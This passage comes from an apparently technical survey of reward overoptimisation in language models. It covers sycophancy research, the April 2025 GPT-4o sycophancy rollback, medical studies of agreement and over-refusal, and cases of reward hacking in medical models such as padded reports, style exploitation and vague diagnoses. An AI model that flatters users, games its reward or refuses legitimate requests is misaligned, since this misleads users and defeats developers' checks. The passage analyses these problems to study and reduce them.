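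*Online DPO* reduces the mismatch by having the policy write new pairs of answers throughout training while a reward model picks the better answer in each pair. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used it to train story-writing models. The reward models were language models that read two stories and named the better one, either immediately or after writing out their reasoning. The gold model had 32 billion parameters and had learned from Reddit votes on stories.

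The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than the judges that answered immediately when both rated a fixed set of stories written by people. But the judges that answered immediately produced policies with higher peak gold ratings in seven of eight matched settings, although the confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in only five. The researchers also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so reasoning itself may not explain the result. Comparing versions of the same reasoning judge avoids that problem, and an earlier version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later one with 82.3%.

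Stronger optimisation sometimes helped here. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold Elo rating from 357 to 1,122. The recorded KL divergence was still below 1, so these policies may not have moved far enough for the gold rating to decline.

### Gold models and human judgement

Nearly all of this evidence relies on a reward model or a language model to judge quality, and these models make errors too. Gao and colleagues show best-of-N answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten drafts, the proxy picked the correct answer, a sponge, which had a gold score (the experiment's measure of quality) of 0.48. With 30,000 drafts, it picked an incorrect answer about potholes, which had a higher gold score of 0.55.

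The judge can also miss faults that appear only across many answers. In one of Raychev and colleagues' settings, when a policy's gold rating was at its highest, 94% of its stories began with the same line. A model that compares two stories at a time cannot detect this repetition. When a different language model compared stories from policies trained by the two kinds of judge, it preferred those from policies trained by immediate-answer judges in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split. The apparent advantage of these judges may therefore come partly from their similarity to the gold model, which also answers immediately and is from the same language-model family.

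Biases that the proxy and the gold model share are harder to detect. All five reward models in Fein and colleagues' audit penalised hedging. If one of them served as the gold model and another as the proxy, a policy that stopped expressing doubt could raise both scores, and this would be measured as an improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that correlation between reward models may limit how well their findings transfer to real settings.

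They also note that their experiments omit the gap between what raters choose and what people want. They give the example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A gold model fitted to those raters' choices would have given this behaviour a high score. The values of N and KL divergence at which quality peaked in these experiments therefore do not show where it would peak for human users.

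## Sycophancy, from the raters' choices to the trained model

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to endorse false or unsound claims that a user states or implies. A gold model fitted to raters' choices would share any preference the raters have for responses that agree with the user, so researchers have looked for the bias first in the choices, then in the reward, and then in the trained policy.

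Sycophancy is easy to provoke. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. The assistants also gave warmer feedback on a poem or an argument when the user said they liked it or had written it.

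### Do raters prefer agreement?

Sharma and colleagues analyzed 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness half of Anthropic's public dataset. GPT-4 described how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, including truthfulness and whether an answer matched the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. With the other features held equal, matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer raters chose. But no feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about 6%, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

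Users are often right, so agreeing with them is often correct. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model judge both whether a user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer endorsed it. The table shows how much more often raters chose the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | Who chose | Gap, all claims | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
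|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dataset | Crowdworkers in the role of the user | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users judging replies to their own questions | +8.6 points | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that raters do not simply like flattery, because much of their preference for agreement appears where agreement is appropriate. They add that a reward model trained on such data could still learn to favor agreement in general, even with users who are wrong. Unlike Sharma and colleagues' regression, their gaps compare whole answers without holding other qualities equal, so raters may have preferred the agreeable answers partly for other reasons.

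A rater might favour agreement because it seems kind, or because the rater shares the user's mistaken belief. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture that if shared mistakes matter much, the bias will be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. The 23-point gap in Chatbot Arena fits this conjecture. But the overall gap is larger in Anthropic's dataset, and the three datasets differ in many other ways, so comparing them does not settle whether the conjecture is right.

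Raters can also prefer a persuasive false answer even when they don't share the user's belief. Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts based on 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they paired an answer that endorsed the misconception with one that corrected it and explained why it was wrong. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions.

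The reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 showed a similar weakness. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the sycophantic answer above the explained correction 45% of the time. Across all the misconceptions, it scored the sycophantic answer above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. These tests are demanding because the researchers had used another reward model to select each sycophantic answer from 4,096 drafts, and an ordinary sycophantic answer would be less convincing.

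### From choices to a reward gap

Suppose a patient writes, "I snore loudly, so at least I must be sleeping deeply." Some answers agree, and others explain that loud snoring can be a sign of sleep apnoea. Comparisons between two agreeing answers, or between two corrections, reveal nothing about whether raters favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues therefore look only at *mixed pairs*, which contain one answer of each kind, and define the statistic

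B(x) = average over mixed pairs of log[P / (1 − P)]

where P is the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing answer. The average weights answers by how often the reference policy produces them.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the logarithm of the odds P/(1 − P) is the difference between the two rewards. If raters' choices follow Bradley–Terry and the reward model fits them perfectly, B(x) equals the average reward of agreeing answers minus the average reward of corrections. For example, if 62% of raters prefer the agreeing answer in every mixed pair, B(x) is about 0.5. The fitted reward might be 1.0 for agreement and 0.5 for correction.

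How often agreement wins does not determine the sign of this gap. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the remaining tenth are so reckless that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all mixed comparisons, but its average log-odds of winning are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 ≈ −0.1, so the reward model scores agreement slightly lower on average.

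Real choices never fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Shapira and colleagues prove that, for a reward fitted to unlimited data,

mean reward gap ≥ B(x) − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

where ε is the average error in the reward model's predicted probabilities for mixed pairs, and all the true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With δ = 0.1 and B(x) = 0.5, an average error of 2 percentage points still guarantees a gap of at least 0.28. An error of 5 points removes the guarantee altogether. Reward models commonly make errors of that size, so the theorem gives a reason to expect a biased reward without ensuring one.

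### From the reward gap to the policy

The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(r/β)/Z(x). (Shapira and colleagues define β as the inverse of the KL weight, so their formulas have βr where these have r/β.) Let A(x, y) be 1 if answer y endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it does not. The average of A under the optimal policy is then the reference policy's average of A·exp(r/β), divided by Z(x). Since Z(x) is the reference policy's average of exp(r/β), subtracting the original rate of agreement leaves a covariance:

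change in agreement = Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / Z(x)

with the covariance taken over the reference policy's answers. Optimisation increases agreement exactly when agreeing answers tend to have higher values of exp(r/β). The same formula holds for any other measurable feature of an answer, such as its length.

Because A is either 0 or 1, the formula simplifies. Let p be the reference policy's rate of agreement, m₁ the average of exp(r/β) among its agreeing answers, and m₀ the average among its corrections. Then

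change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z(x), where Z(x) = p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀

Suppose the reference policy agrees with the snoring patient 30% of the time, and the reward is 1.0 for agreement and 0.5 for correction. At β = 1, m₁ = 2.72 and m₀ = 1.65, so Z(x) = 1.97. Agreement rises by 0.3 × 0.7 × 1.07 / 1.97 ≈ 0.11, to 41%. At β = 0.25 it rises to 76%, and at β = 0.1 to 98%.

When optimisation is weak (large β), exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so agreement changes by approximately p(1 − p) times the mean reward gap, divided by β. At β = 10, this approximation gives a rise of 1.05 percentage points in the example, and the exact rise is 1.06. In this range, whether agreement rises or falls depends only on whether agreeing answers score higher on average.

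Strong optimisation can reverse that direction, because the exponential gives the highest scores so much weight. Suppose instead that every correction scores 1, while 99% of agreeing answers score 0 and the remaining 1% score 3, so that corrections score far higher on average. Under mild optimisation (β = 1), agreement falls from 30% to 16%. Under strong optimisation (β = 0.25), it rises to 93%, and nearly all the agreeing answers are the rare ones that score 3. A developer who tested only mild optimisation would conclude that training reduces sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur in either direction.

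The factor p(1 − p) means that training has little effect if the reference policy almost never agrees with the false belief. Shapira and colleagues suggest that this largely protects a model that is confident in its own knowledge, but the protection weakens as β falls. If the reference policy agrees once in 1,000 answers and agreement scores 0.5 points higher, the optimal policy agrees 0.7% of the time at β = 0.25 but 96% of the time at β = 0.05.

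Best-of-N follows a similar rule. If U is the fraction of the reference policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer, the change in agreement is N times the covariance between A and U^(N−1). In the first example, every agreeing answer outscores every correction, so the user receives an agreeing answer whenever any of the N drafts agrees. With four drafts, agreement rises from 30% to 76%.

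Preference training therefore has no built-in tendency to increase sycophancy. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes in a survey of evaluation failures that whether sycophancy increases or decreases depends on the bias in the comparisons. Sharma and colleagues observed both outcomes with the Claude 2 reward model. Two forms of sycophancy, biased feedback and repetition of the user's mistakes, increased during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 drafts from an earlier model, repetition of mistakes and the tendency to adopt a user's suggested answer both decreased.

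Even when sycophancy decreases, more of it can remain than a better reward would leave. Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 answers to each misconception and used the Claude 2 reward model to choose among them. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen answers were sycophantic, compared with about 25% when a perfect judge of truthfulness chose from the same answers.

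### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose to subtract a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. They look for the policy closest in KL divergence to the ordinary optimum among those that agree no more often than the reference policy did. They prove that there is exactly one and that it results from setting

λ = β · log(m₁/m₀)

or zero if that number is negative. In the snoring example λ is 0.5, which lowers the reward for agreement to that of a correction and returns agreement to 30%. Because every agreeing answer loses the same amount, the penalty does not disturb the policy's preferences among agreeing answers or among corrections. When scores vary within each group, the right penalty depends on β. The example with rare high-scoring answers needs no penalty at β = 1 and a penalty of 0.85 at β = 0.25.

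The correction is also minimal in that it only prevents training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. A policy that agreed with 30% of them before training will still do so afterward. Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest one value for all prompts that contain a false belief. That keeps the average rate of agreement from rising, but agreement can still increase on some prompts if it falls on others.

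To apply the penalty, a developer has to know both that the user's belief is false and that the answer endorses it. If the penalty applied to all agreement, the model would learn to contradict users who are right. Detecting endorsement requires an automatic *agreement detector*, which might be another language model or a small classifier run on the policy's internal activations. Endorsement can be hard to recognise when it is implicit. A reply that congratulates the patient on sleeping through the night never states that snoring is a sign of deep sleep, but the patient will probably take it as confirmation.

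The detector is another proxy, so optimisation magnifies the effect of small gaps in it. Suppose it misses one in ten of the reference policy's agreeing answers in the snoring example. Those answers keep their reward of 1.0, while everything else scores 0.5. At β = 0.25, the trained policy agrees in 41% of its answers instead of staying at 30%. At β = 0.05, more than 99% of its answers are agreeing answers that the detector misses.

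Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this risk and did not train a model with the penalty. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. Whether the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of preference training than a cruder one remains untested.

### How often rewards favour agreement

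Shapira and colleagues tested the first part of their account on three open reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They used factual questions that Sharma and colleagues had paired with a user's mistaken suggestion or with the challenge "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 answers that supported the user's position and 64 that put accuracy first. The reward models then scored the answers.

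On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher for the "Are you sure?" challenge. Correcting answers therefore scored higher on most prompts, so the result does not show that optimisation would raise the overall rate of sycophancy. That would depend on the size of the score gaps and how often the policy agreed to begin with.

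The measured gaps may also reflect style, not only agreement. One instruction produces encouraging responses and the other corrective ones, and style affects reward models' scores, as their penalty on hedging shows. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this problem but did not control for length or tone. Some of the prompts are also odd tests of truthfulness. In one of three that they sampled at random, the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue, which is not a false belief.

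In a second experiment, they divided the prompts by whether the reward favoured agreement or correction, then applied best-of-N to a different language model without instructing it to take either side. As N increased, agreement rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others, as predicted. A strong relationship was likely because the same reward model measured the gap and selected the drafts. Still, the experiment shows that a gap measured on artificial answers from one model can predict how ordinary answers from another will change.

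They also compared that model with a public version trained with reinforcement learning from the same starting point, and the trained version was more sycophantic. They had not trained it themselves on the reward models they measured, so the comparison does not link the rise in sycophancy after training to the gaps.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had to withdraw a version of ChatGPT in 2025 after changing its reward signals. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o, fully released on 25 April, made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

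OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with fresher data and changes to memory. The company believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the problem worse because they can favour agreeable answers.

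Shapira and colleagues' analysis shows how this could happen without a fault in any single signal. When a developer adds up several rewards, the gap between agreement and correction in the total is the weighted sum of the gaps in each reward. Suppose the primary signal scores agreement with false beliefs 0.4 points lower than correction, and user ratings score it 0.6 points higher. With weights of 80% and 20%, the total favours correction by 0.2 points. With equal weights, it favours agreement by 0.1 points. OpenAI has not published its weights or gaps, so these numbers are illustrative.

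Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because the users had reacted well. The trial could hardly have provided an independent check, because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If users reward agreement in training data, they will probably reward it in a trial as well.

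The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It later promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about the model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

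This is the best-documented case in which a developer attributes sycophancy in a widely used product to its reward signals. But OpenAI described its diagnosis as an early assessment and has not published a comparison of models trained with and without the user ratings. Because the update changed several things at once, it remains uncertain how much each contributed.

### Illogical requests about drugs

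Medical studies usually test finished models from the outside. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked five language models to write misleading advice about drugs that have two names, with requests such as "Tell me why acetaminophen is safer than tylenol". Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen, so no truthful answer can do what the user asks. Ignorance is an unlikely explanation for a false answer, because the models had matched these names almost perfectly in earlier tests.

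GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests, and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 complied with 47. The 70-billion-parameter version did best, rejecting 21. Chen and colleagues then added a sentence that allowed the model to refuse, a reminder to recall the relevant facts, or both.

| Model | Rejected, original request | Rejected, with both additions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 94% |
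| GPT-4o | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 62% |
| Llama 3, 70B | 42% | 92% |

Permission to refuse was enough to make GPT-4 and GPT-4o reject over 60% of the requests, but it had little effect on the Llama models. With both additions, the small Llama model refused much more often but usually did not give the correct reason. A patient who learns only that the model won't answer may still believe the drugs are different.

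Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned two of the models on 300 illogical requests paired with clear refusals. On 100 requests about cancer drugs outside the training set, GPT-4o-mini's rejection rate rose from 12% to 100%, and the small Llama model's from 30% to 99%. The models also learned to reject similar mistakes about writers, singers and places. Their scores on ten general and medical benchmarks hardly changed.

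Fine-tuning also led the models to refuse some reasonable requests, a problem these benchmarks did not show. When Chen and colleagues gave the fine-tuned models 20 such requests, GPT-4o-mini answered only 15 and Llama only 12. The researchers consider this an acceptable balance because the models explained their refusals. The rates are imprecise with so few requests, but a medical assistant that refuses a quarter or more of legitimate questions would be of limited use.

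### Anxious patients with aneurysms

A patient's fears can influence a model's advice even when the patient states no false belief. In *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations*, Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues (2026) studied 67 people with unruptured brain aneurysms, bulges in an artery that may bleed if left alone but are also risky to treat. A hospital's specialist team had recommended observation for 49 of them and treatment for 18. The study gave Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and ChatGPT-5.4 four versions of each case. One was a clinician's summary, and the other three were in the patient's voice, either neutral, afraid of treatment or afraid of leaving the aneurysm untreated. The researchers ran each version five times and took the majority recommendation.

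The table gives the number of cases in which each model recommended treatment and, in brackets, the number in which it gave no definite answer.

| Model | Clinician's summary | Neutral patient | Afraid of treatment | Afraid of no treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 32 (0) | 21 (4) | 24 (1) | 20 (6) |
| Claude | 23 (0) | 24 (4) | 15 (13) | 19 (7) |
| ChatGPT | 29 (0) | 29 (0) | 29 (1) | 32 (0) |

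Narayan and colleagues describe these changes as sycophancy, but the pattern only partly fits. A model that told patients what they wanted to hear would recommend treatment less often to those who feared treatment than to those who feared leaving the aneurysm untreated. Claude and ChatGPT showed this difference by small margins, while Gemini showed the opposite. Claude also recommended treatment less often to patients who feared leaving the aneurysm untreated than to neutral patients.

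Fear had its clearest effect on Claude. When the patient was afraid of treatment, Claude changed from recommending treatment to making no firm recommendation in ten cases, and never changed the other way. Putting the case in the patient's voice was enough to make Gemini withdraw seven recommendations to treat, and to shift both Gemini and ChatGPT from open surgery towards coiling, a less invasive procedure.

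Across the three models, adding fear brought 10 definite recommendations into agreement with the specialists' decision and took 18 out of agreement. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur nearly one time in five. Also, not every change was necessarily a mistake, because these decisions are finely balanced and a patient's fear of surgery can be a legitimate reason to choose differently, unlike a belief that Tylenol and acetaminophen are different drugs.

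### Why tests of finished models leave the cause open

Both medical studies link their findings to preference training. Narayan and colleagues go further and attribute Claude's reluctance to commit itself to Anthropic's use of a written constitution, although their experiment changed only the prompt. A finished model's behaviour cannot identify its cause in this way. In the simple case where all agreeing answers have one score and all corrections another, the optimal policy satisfies

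odds of agreement after training = odds before training × exp(reward gap / β)

A model that agrees with 76% of false beliefs might have started at 30% and been trained at β = 0.25 on a reward that favoured agreement by 0.5 points. It might equally have started at 76% and been trained on an unbiased reward, or started at 90% and been trained on a reward that favoured correction. Distinguishing these cases requires both the policy from before reward training and the reward itself, and outside researchers rarely have either for commercial models.

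Sycophancy may also have causes other than the reward model. Sharma and colleagues found it in Claude 2 at the start of reinforcement learning, and they infer that training on web text and example answers probably contributed. The text that accompanies a question can also increase sycophancy. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user immediately before the question, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by 7 percentage points on average. The rewards were the same in both conditions, although earlier reward training may have made the models more responsive to such profiles.

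The most direct test of the reward's role is to train the same model on rewards that differ in how they treat agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues came close to this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a language model as the judge. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, they trained the model once with the judge instructed to reward the value and once with it instructed to reward the opposite. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the judge rewarded the value and 36.9% when it rewarded the opposite, and it was higher in the first case for all 20 values.

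They had deliberately picked values likely to produce this result, and 20 values chosen at random gave differences in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that a reward can cause sycophancy, but not how much of the sycophancy in deployed models comes from human raters' choices.

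## Reward hacking in medical language models

Outsiders can rarely inspect the rewards used to train commercial assistants, but several research groups have trained medical models on rewards they designed and described how the models exploited them. Some of these rewards came from a learned judge, which compares texts and can err in undocumented ways. Others came from a fixed rule, whose gaps a careful reader can find before training starts.

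### Longer radiology reports

Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CheXalign*, trained models to write the findings section of chest X-ray reports. Collecting radiologists' preferences would have cost too much, so the researchers used reports that radiologists had already written. CheXagent, an 8-billion-parameter model that takes both images and text, generated four reports for each of 80,000 training examples. One of two automatic metrics scored each report against the radiologist's, and the best and worst became a preference pair. The metrics were GREEN, a language model specialised in comparing radiology reports, and BERTScore, a general measure of text similarity.

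The reports that GREEN scored higher were only about 7% longer than those it scored lower. But when the researchers trained CheXagent with DPO and kept the settings that gave the highest GREEN score, the average report grew from 55.8 to 140.2 words, compared with 58.4 for the radiologists' reports. The researchers found the problem by plotting score against length, and most of the added text repeated earlier statements. A judge that gives credit for each correct finding may give it again when the finding is repeated.

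As a remedy, Hein and colleagues divided the score by the excess length:

length-controlled GREEN = GREEN / max(report length / reference length, 1)

A report twice as long as the radiologist's loses half its score, while one shorter than the radiologist's loses nothing. This score served only to choose among training settings, because relabelling the pairs and retraining would have taken too much computation. The table shows the score's effect on DPO and four related methods. KTO learns from answers individually marked good or bad, and ORPO adds a penalty on rejected answers to ordinary fine-tuning. The last two columns give an average accuracy from CheXbert. This program extracts 14 labels, such as pneumonia or fracture, from the generated report and the radiologist's, then compares them.

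| Training method | Words, settings chosen by GREEN | Words, settings chosen by length-controlled GREEN | CheXbert, GREEN as judge | CheXbert, BERTScore as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8 | 55.8 | 47.9 | 47.9 |
| DPO | 140.2 | 68.7 | 51.4 | 53.7 |
| DPO with a length penalty | 111.5 | 53.5 | 48.1 | 53.0 |
| IPO | 100.2 | 58.0 | 49.3 | 53.8 |
| KTO | 71.3 | 55.9 | 51.7 | 54.6 |
| ORPO | 63.1 | 63.1 | 51.5 | 53.1 |

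Training against GREEN made the reports more accurate by CheXbert's measure, at least once the researchers had controlled for length. The GREEN column covers the shorter reports, so it doesn't show whether the 140-word reports were worse.

The third row suggests that length was not the only problem. With a length penalty in the training loss, reports were slightly shorter than before training and their GREEN score rose by 29%, but the CheXbert average barely changed. Either the model learned to exploit the judge in some other way, or GREEN detects improvements that CheXbert's 14 labels cannot capture, such as in the location or severity of a finding.

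BERTScore, which is not designed for radiology, produced better CheXbert results than GREEN with every method. Hein and colleagues suspect overoptimisation of GREEN. The order reversed with CheXagent-2, a newer and stronger model, where DPO raised the average from 55.1 to 56.4 with GREEN as judge but lowered it to 55.0 with BERTScore. A radiologist who reviewed three cases also viewed the GREEN-trained reports more favourably.

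The CheXagent-2 results suggest that the preference data alone don't reliably predict the exploit. In CheXagent-2's pairs, the reports that GREEN preferred were 19% longer than the rejected ones, a much wider gap than in CheXagent's, but training lengthened the model's reports by no more than 30%. Some of that growth was probably an improvement, because its reports averaged 46.8 words before training, well below the radiologists' average.

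### What the reference reports leave out

Both judges treat the radiologist's report as the truth. In *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) checked that assumption by comparing existing reports with radiologists' fresh readings of the same images. The reports did not mention 14 of 32 enlarged hearts, 21 of 55 cases of atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) and 16 of 142 pleural effusions (fluid around a lung). These omissions are not necessarily diagnostic errors, because when a doctor orders an X-ray to check the position of a tube, the report may cover only the tube.

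A reward based on such reports penalises a model for correctly mentioning an enlarged heart, and length control adds to the penalty if the mention makes the report longer than the reference. The policy can then raise its score by omitting subtle findings. Kobayashi and colleagues describe this as corruption of the preference labels rather than as reward hacking, but the policy would learn to omit the findings whichever term is used.

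Their remedy starts from a report that the model has written and edits it into two versions, one that mentions a given finding and one that omits it. If the radiologist's report mentions the finding, the first version is better. If it doesn't, the right answer is unknown, and the loss has to allow for that:

loss = α · L⁺(reported cases) + L⁻(all cases) − α · L⁻(reported cases)

L⁺ and L⁻ are the average losses when the target is the version with the finding and the version without it, respectively, and α is the share of images that truly show the finding. Suppose 30 of 100 X-rays show an enlarged heart and 17 reports mention it. Ordinary preference training would treat omission as correct for the other 83, which is wrong for 13 of them. The corrected loss uses omission as the target for all 100, then subtracts an estimate of what the 30 true cases contributed, based on the 17 reported cases.

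That estimate is sound only if the 17 enlarged hearts that were reported resemble the 13 that were not. They may not, since radiologists are more likely to leave out mild enlargement. Kobayashi and colleagues reduce the problem by treating each combination of finding, location and severity separately. They report higher detection rates for several conditions, but a developer would still need a good estimate of α for every combination.

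### Learning the style of expert answers

Another easy way to get preference data is to pair an expert's reference answer, marked preferred, with the model's own answer, marked rejected. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) studies what models that answer questions about medical images learn from such pairs. Reference answers tend to be short and structured, while models write longer explanations, so the two answers differ in style in practically every pair, whether or not the model made a clinical mistake.

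DPO makes this difference easy to exploit because its loss depends only on a sum over all the words of each answer. With β = 0.1, the value used in the study, the implicit reward model gives the preferred answer an 88% chance of winning once the logarithms of the probability changes add up to 20 in its favour. A change of style spread over the whole answer can reach that total much more easily than a change to one word. For example, training could make each of 40 words in the preferred answer about 1.65 times as probable. If the answers differed only in saying "left" instead of "right", the relative probability of that one word would have to change by a factor of about 485 million.

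The researchers noticed the exploit by tracking reward accuracy and medical accuracy. *Reward accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the implicit reward is higher for the preferred answer, rose during training. Medical accuracy did not, although the answers came to match the references in length. The next table compares the accuracy of HuatuoGPT-Vision, a 7-billion-parameter medical model, after DPO training on pairs built in three ways. SLAKE and VQA-RAD are collections of questions about medical images. Closed questions have a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no.

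| Preference pairs | SLAKE, closed | SLAKE, open | VQA-RAD, closed | VQA-RAD, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 70.3% | 47.5% | 68.6% | 40.5% |
| Reference preferred to the model's answer | 73.6% | 47.8% | 70.9% | 38.9% |
| Both answers in the reference style | 80.8% | 52.4% | 73.6% | 44.2% |
| Both answers in the model's style | 79.4% | 55.4% | 71.7% | 39.5% |

On open questions, training on pairs of answers with mismatched styles produced almost no improvement. Training on pairs with matched styles beat the untrained model in seven of eight comparisons and beat training on mismatched pairs in all eight. The choice of shared style had a less consistent effect. The model's own style worked best on SLAKE's open questions, but the reference style did better on VQA-RAD, where answers are short.

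Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues base a fuller remedy on the last row. They correct only the wrong clinical words in the model's answer, or introduce a clinical error if the answer was right, and reward only the words that differ between the two versions. This beat ordinary DPO by an average of 5.3 points with HuatuoGPT-Vision and 4.7 with a 4-billion-parameter general model. Concentrating the reward on a few words also made training fragile. Without a KL penalty, the GREEN score of the generated X-ray reports fell from 80.7 to 58.4.

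Another step in the method is harder to defend. To stop the model from guessing correctly without evidence, the researchers add noise to the part of the image that a question concerns and mark the *wrong* answer as preferred. But the wrong answer is just as definite as the right one, and a doctor would want the model to say that the image is unreadable. The average score was 69.3 without this step and 69.7 with it.

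### Padded and vague diagnoses

Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 959 pathology cases. From a patient's history and a description of the tissue under the microscope, the model lists up to ten possible diagnoses, the most likely first, and requests further tests. Another Qwen model, with 32 billion parameters, acts as verifier and decides whether any entry on the list matches the true diagnosis. If entry i of n matches, the reward is

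e^(−i/τ) / (e^(−1/τ) + e^(−2/τ) + … + e^(−n/τ))

and otherwise it is zero. With τ = 0.8, the value for the first stage, and a list of five, a match in first place earns 0.71, in second place 0.20 and in fifth place 0.005.

The model learned two exploits. It added rare diseases to every patient's list, including diseases impossible for the patient's sex, because a few training cases had rare answers. It also gave vague diagnoses, which the verifier tended to accept because they match many conditions. "Spindle cell tumour", for example, covers dozens of distinct diseases. If a specific first guess is right 30% of the time and the verifier accepts a vague one 80% of the time, the vague guess earns an average reward of 0.57, compared with 0.21 for the specific one.

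The formula shows when padding pays. Let w be the reward for a match in the new last place. Adding an entry there multiplies the reward for every earlier place by 1 − w, so if p is the chance that the new entry is the one that matches and R is the average reward without it, the average reward changes by

w · (p − R)

Adding a disease with a 1% chance of being correct therefore lowers the expected reward when the model already has a good idea of the diagnosis, and raises it when the model has none. Under a simpler rule that gives 1 for a match anywhere on the list, adding a disease with probability p raises the expected reward by p, so a longer list is always better. When Hua and colleagues tried that rule, the model listed 9.6 diagnoses on average, close to the limit of ten, compared with 7.4 under their final reward, which raises τ to 1.5 once test results are available. Under the simpler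 rule, the lists included the true diagnosis slightly less often (62.4% against 64.8%), and the final diagnosis was right less often (31.4% against 38.2%).

To counter the remaining exploits, they added a penalty of 0.3 and two instructions for the verifier. It must flag diagnoses that contradict known facts and compare each diagnosis with the conditions that the original case report considered and ruled out. A diagnosis that also matches most of those conditions is too vague. The second check is clever because it doesn't require a definition of vagueness, but only 384 of the 959 training cases listed ruled-out conditions.

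The main results measure accuracy, not how often the exploits occurred before and after the remedy. Hua and colleagues had three other language models judge the test answers to avoid rewarding agreement with the training verifier. On 110 English cases, the trained model's lists contained the right diagnosis 68.8% of the time as judged by Qwen2.5-Max and 56.4% as judged by GPT-5. Qwen2.5-Max belongs to the same family as the training verifier, so the trained model may have learned what that family accepts. But on 276 Chinese cases, the gap between the two judges was only 6.5 points, and other models' answers showed similar gaps. A human expert who checked 50 cases found the right diagnosis in 68% of the lists.

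Verifier quality also mattered in training. The researchers tried a 7-billion-parameter verifier to save computation, but it made so many counting and judgment errors that they went back to the larger one.

### Examination answers without reasoning

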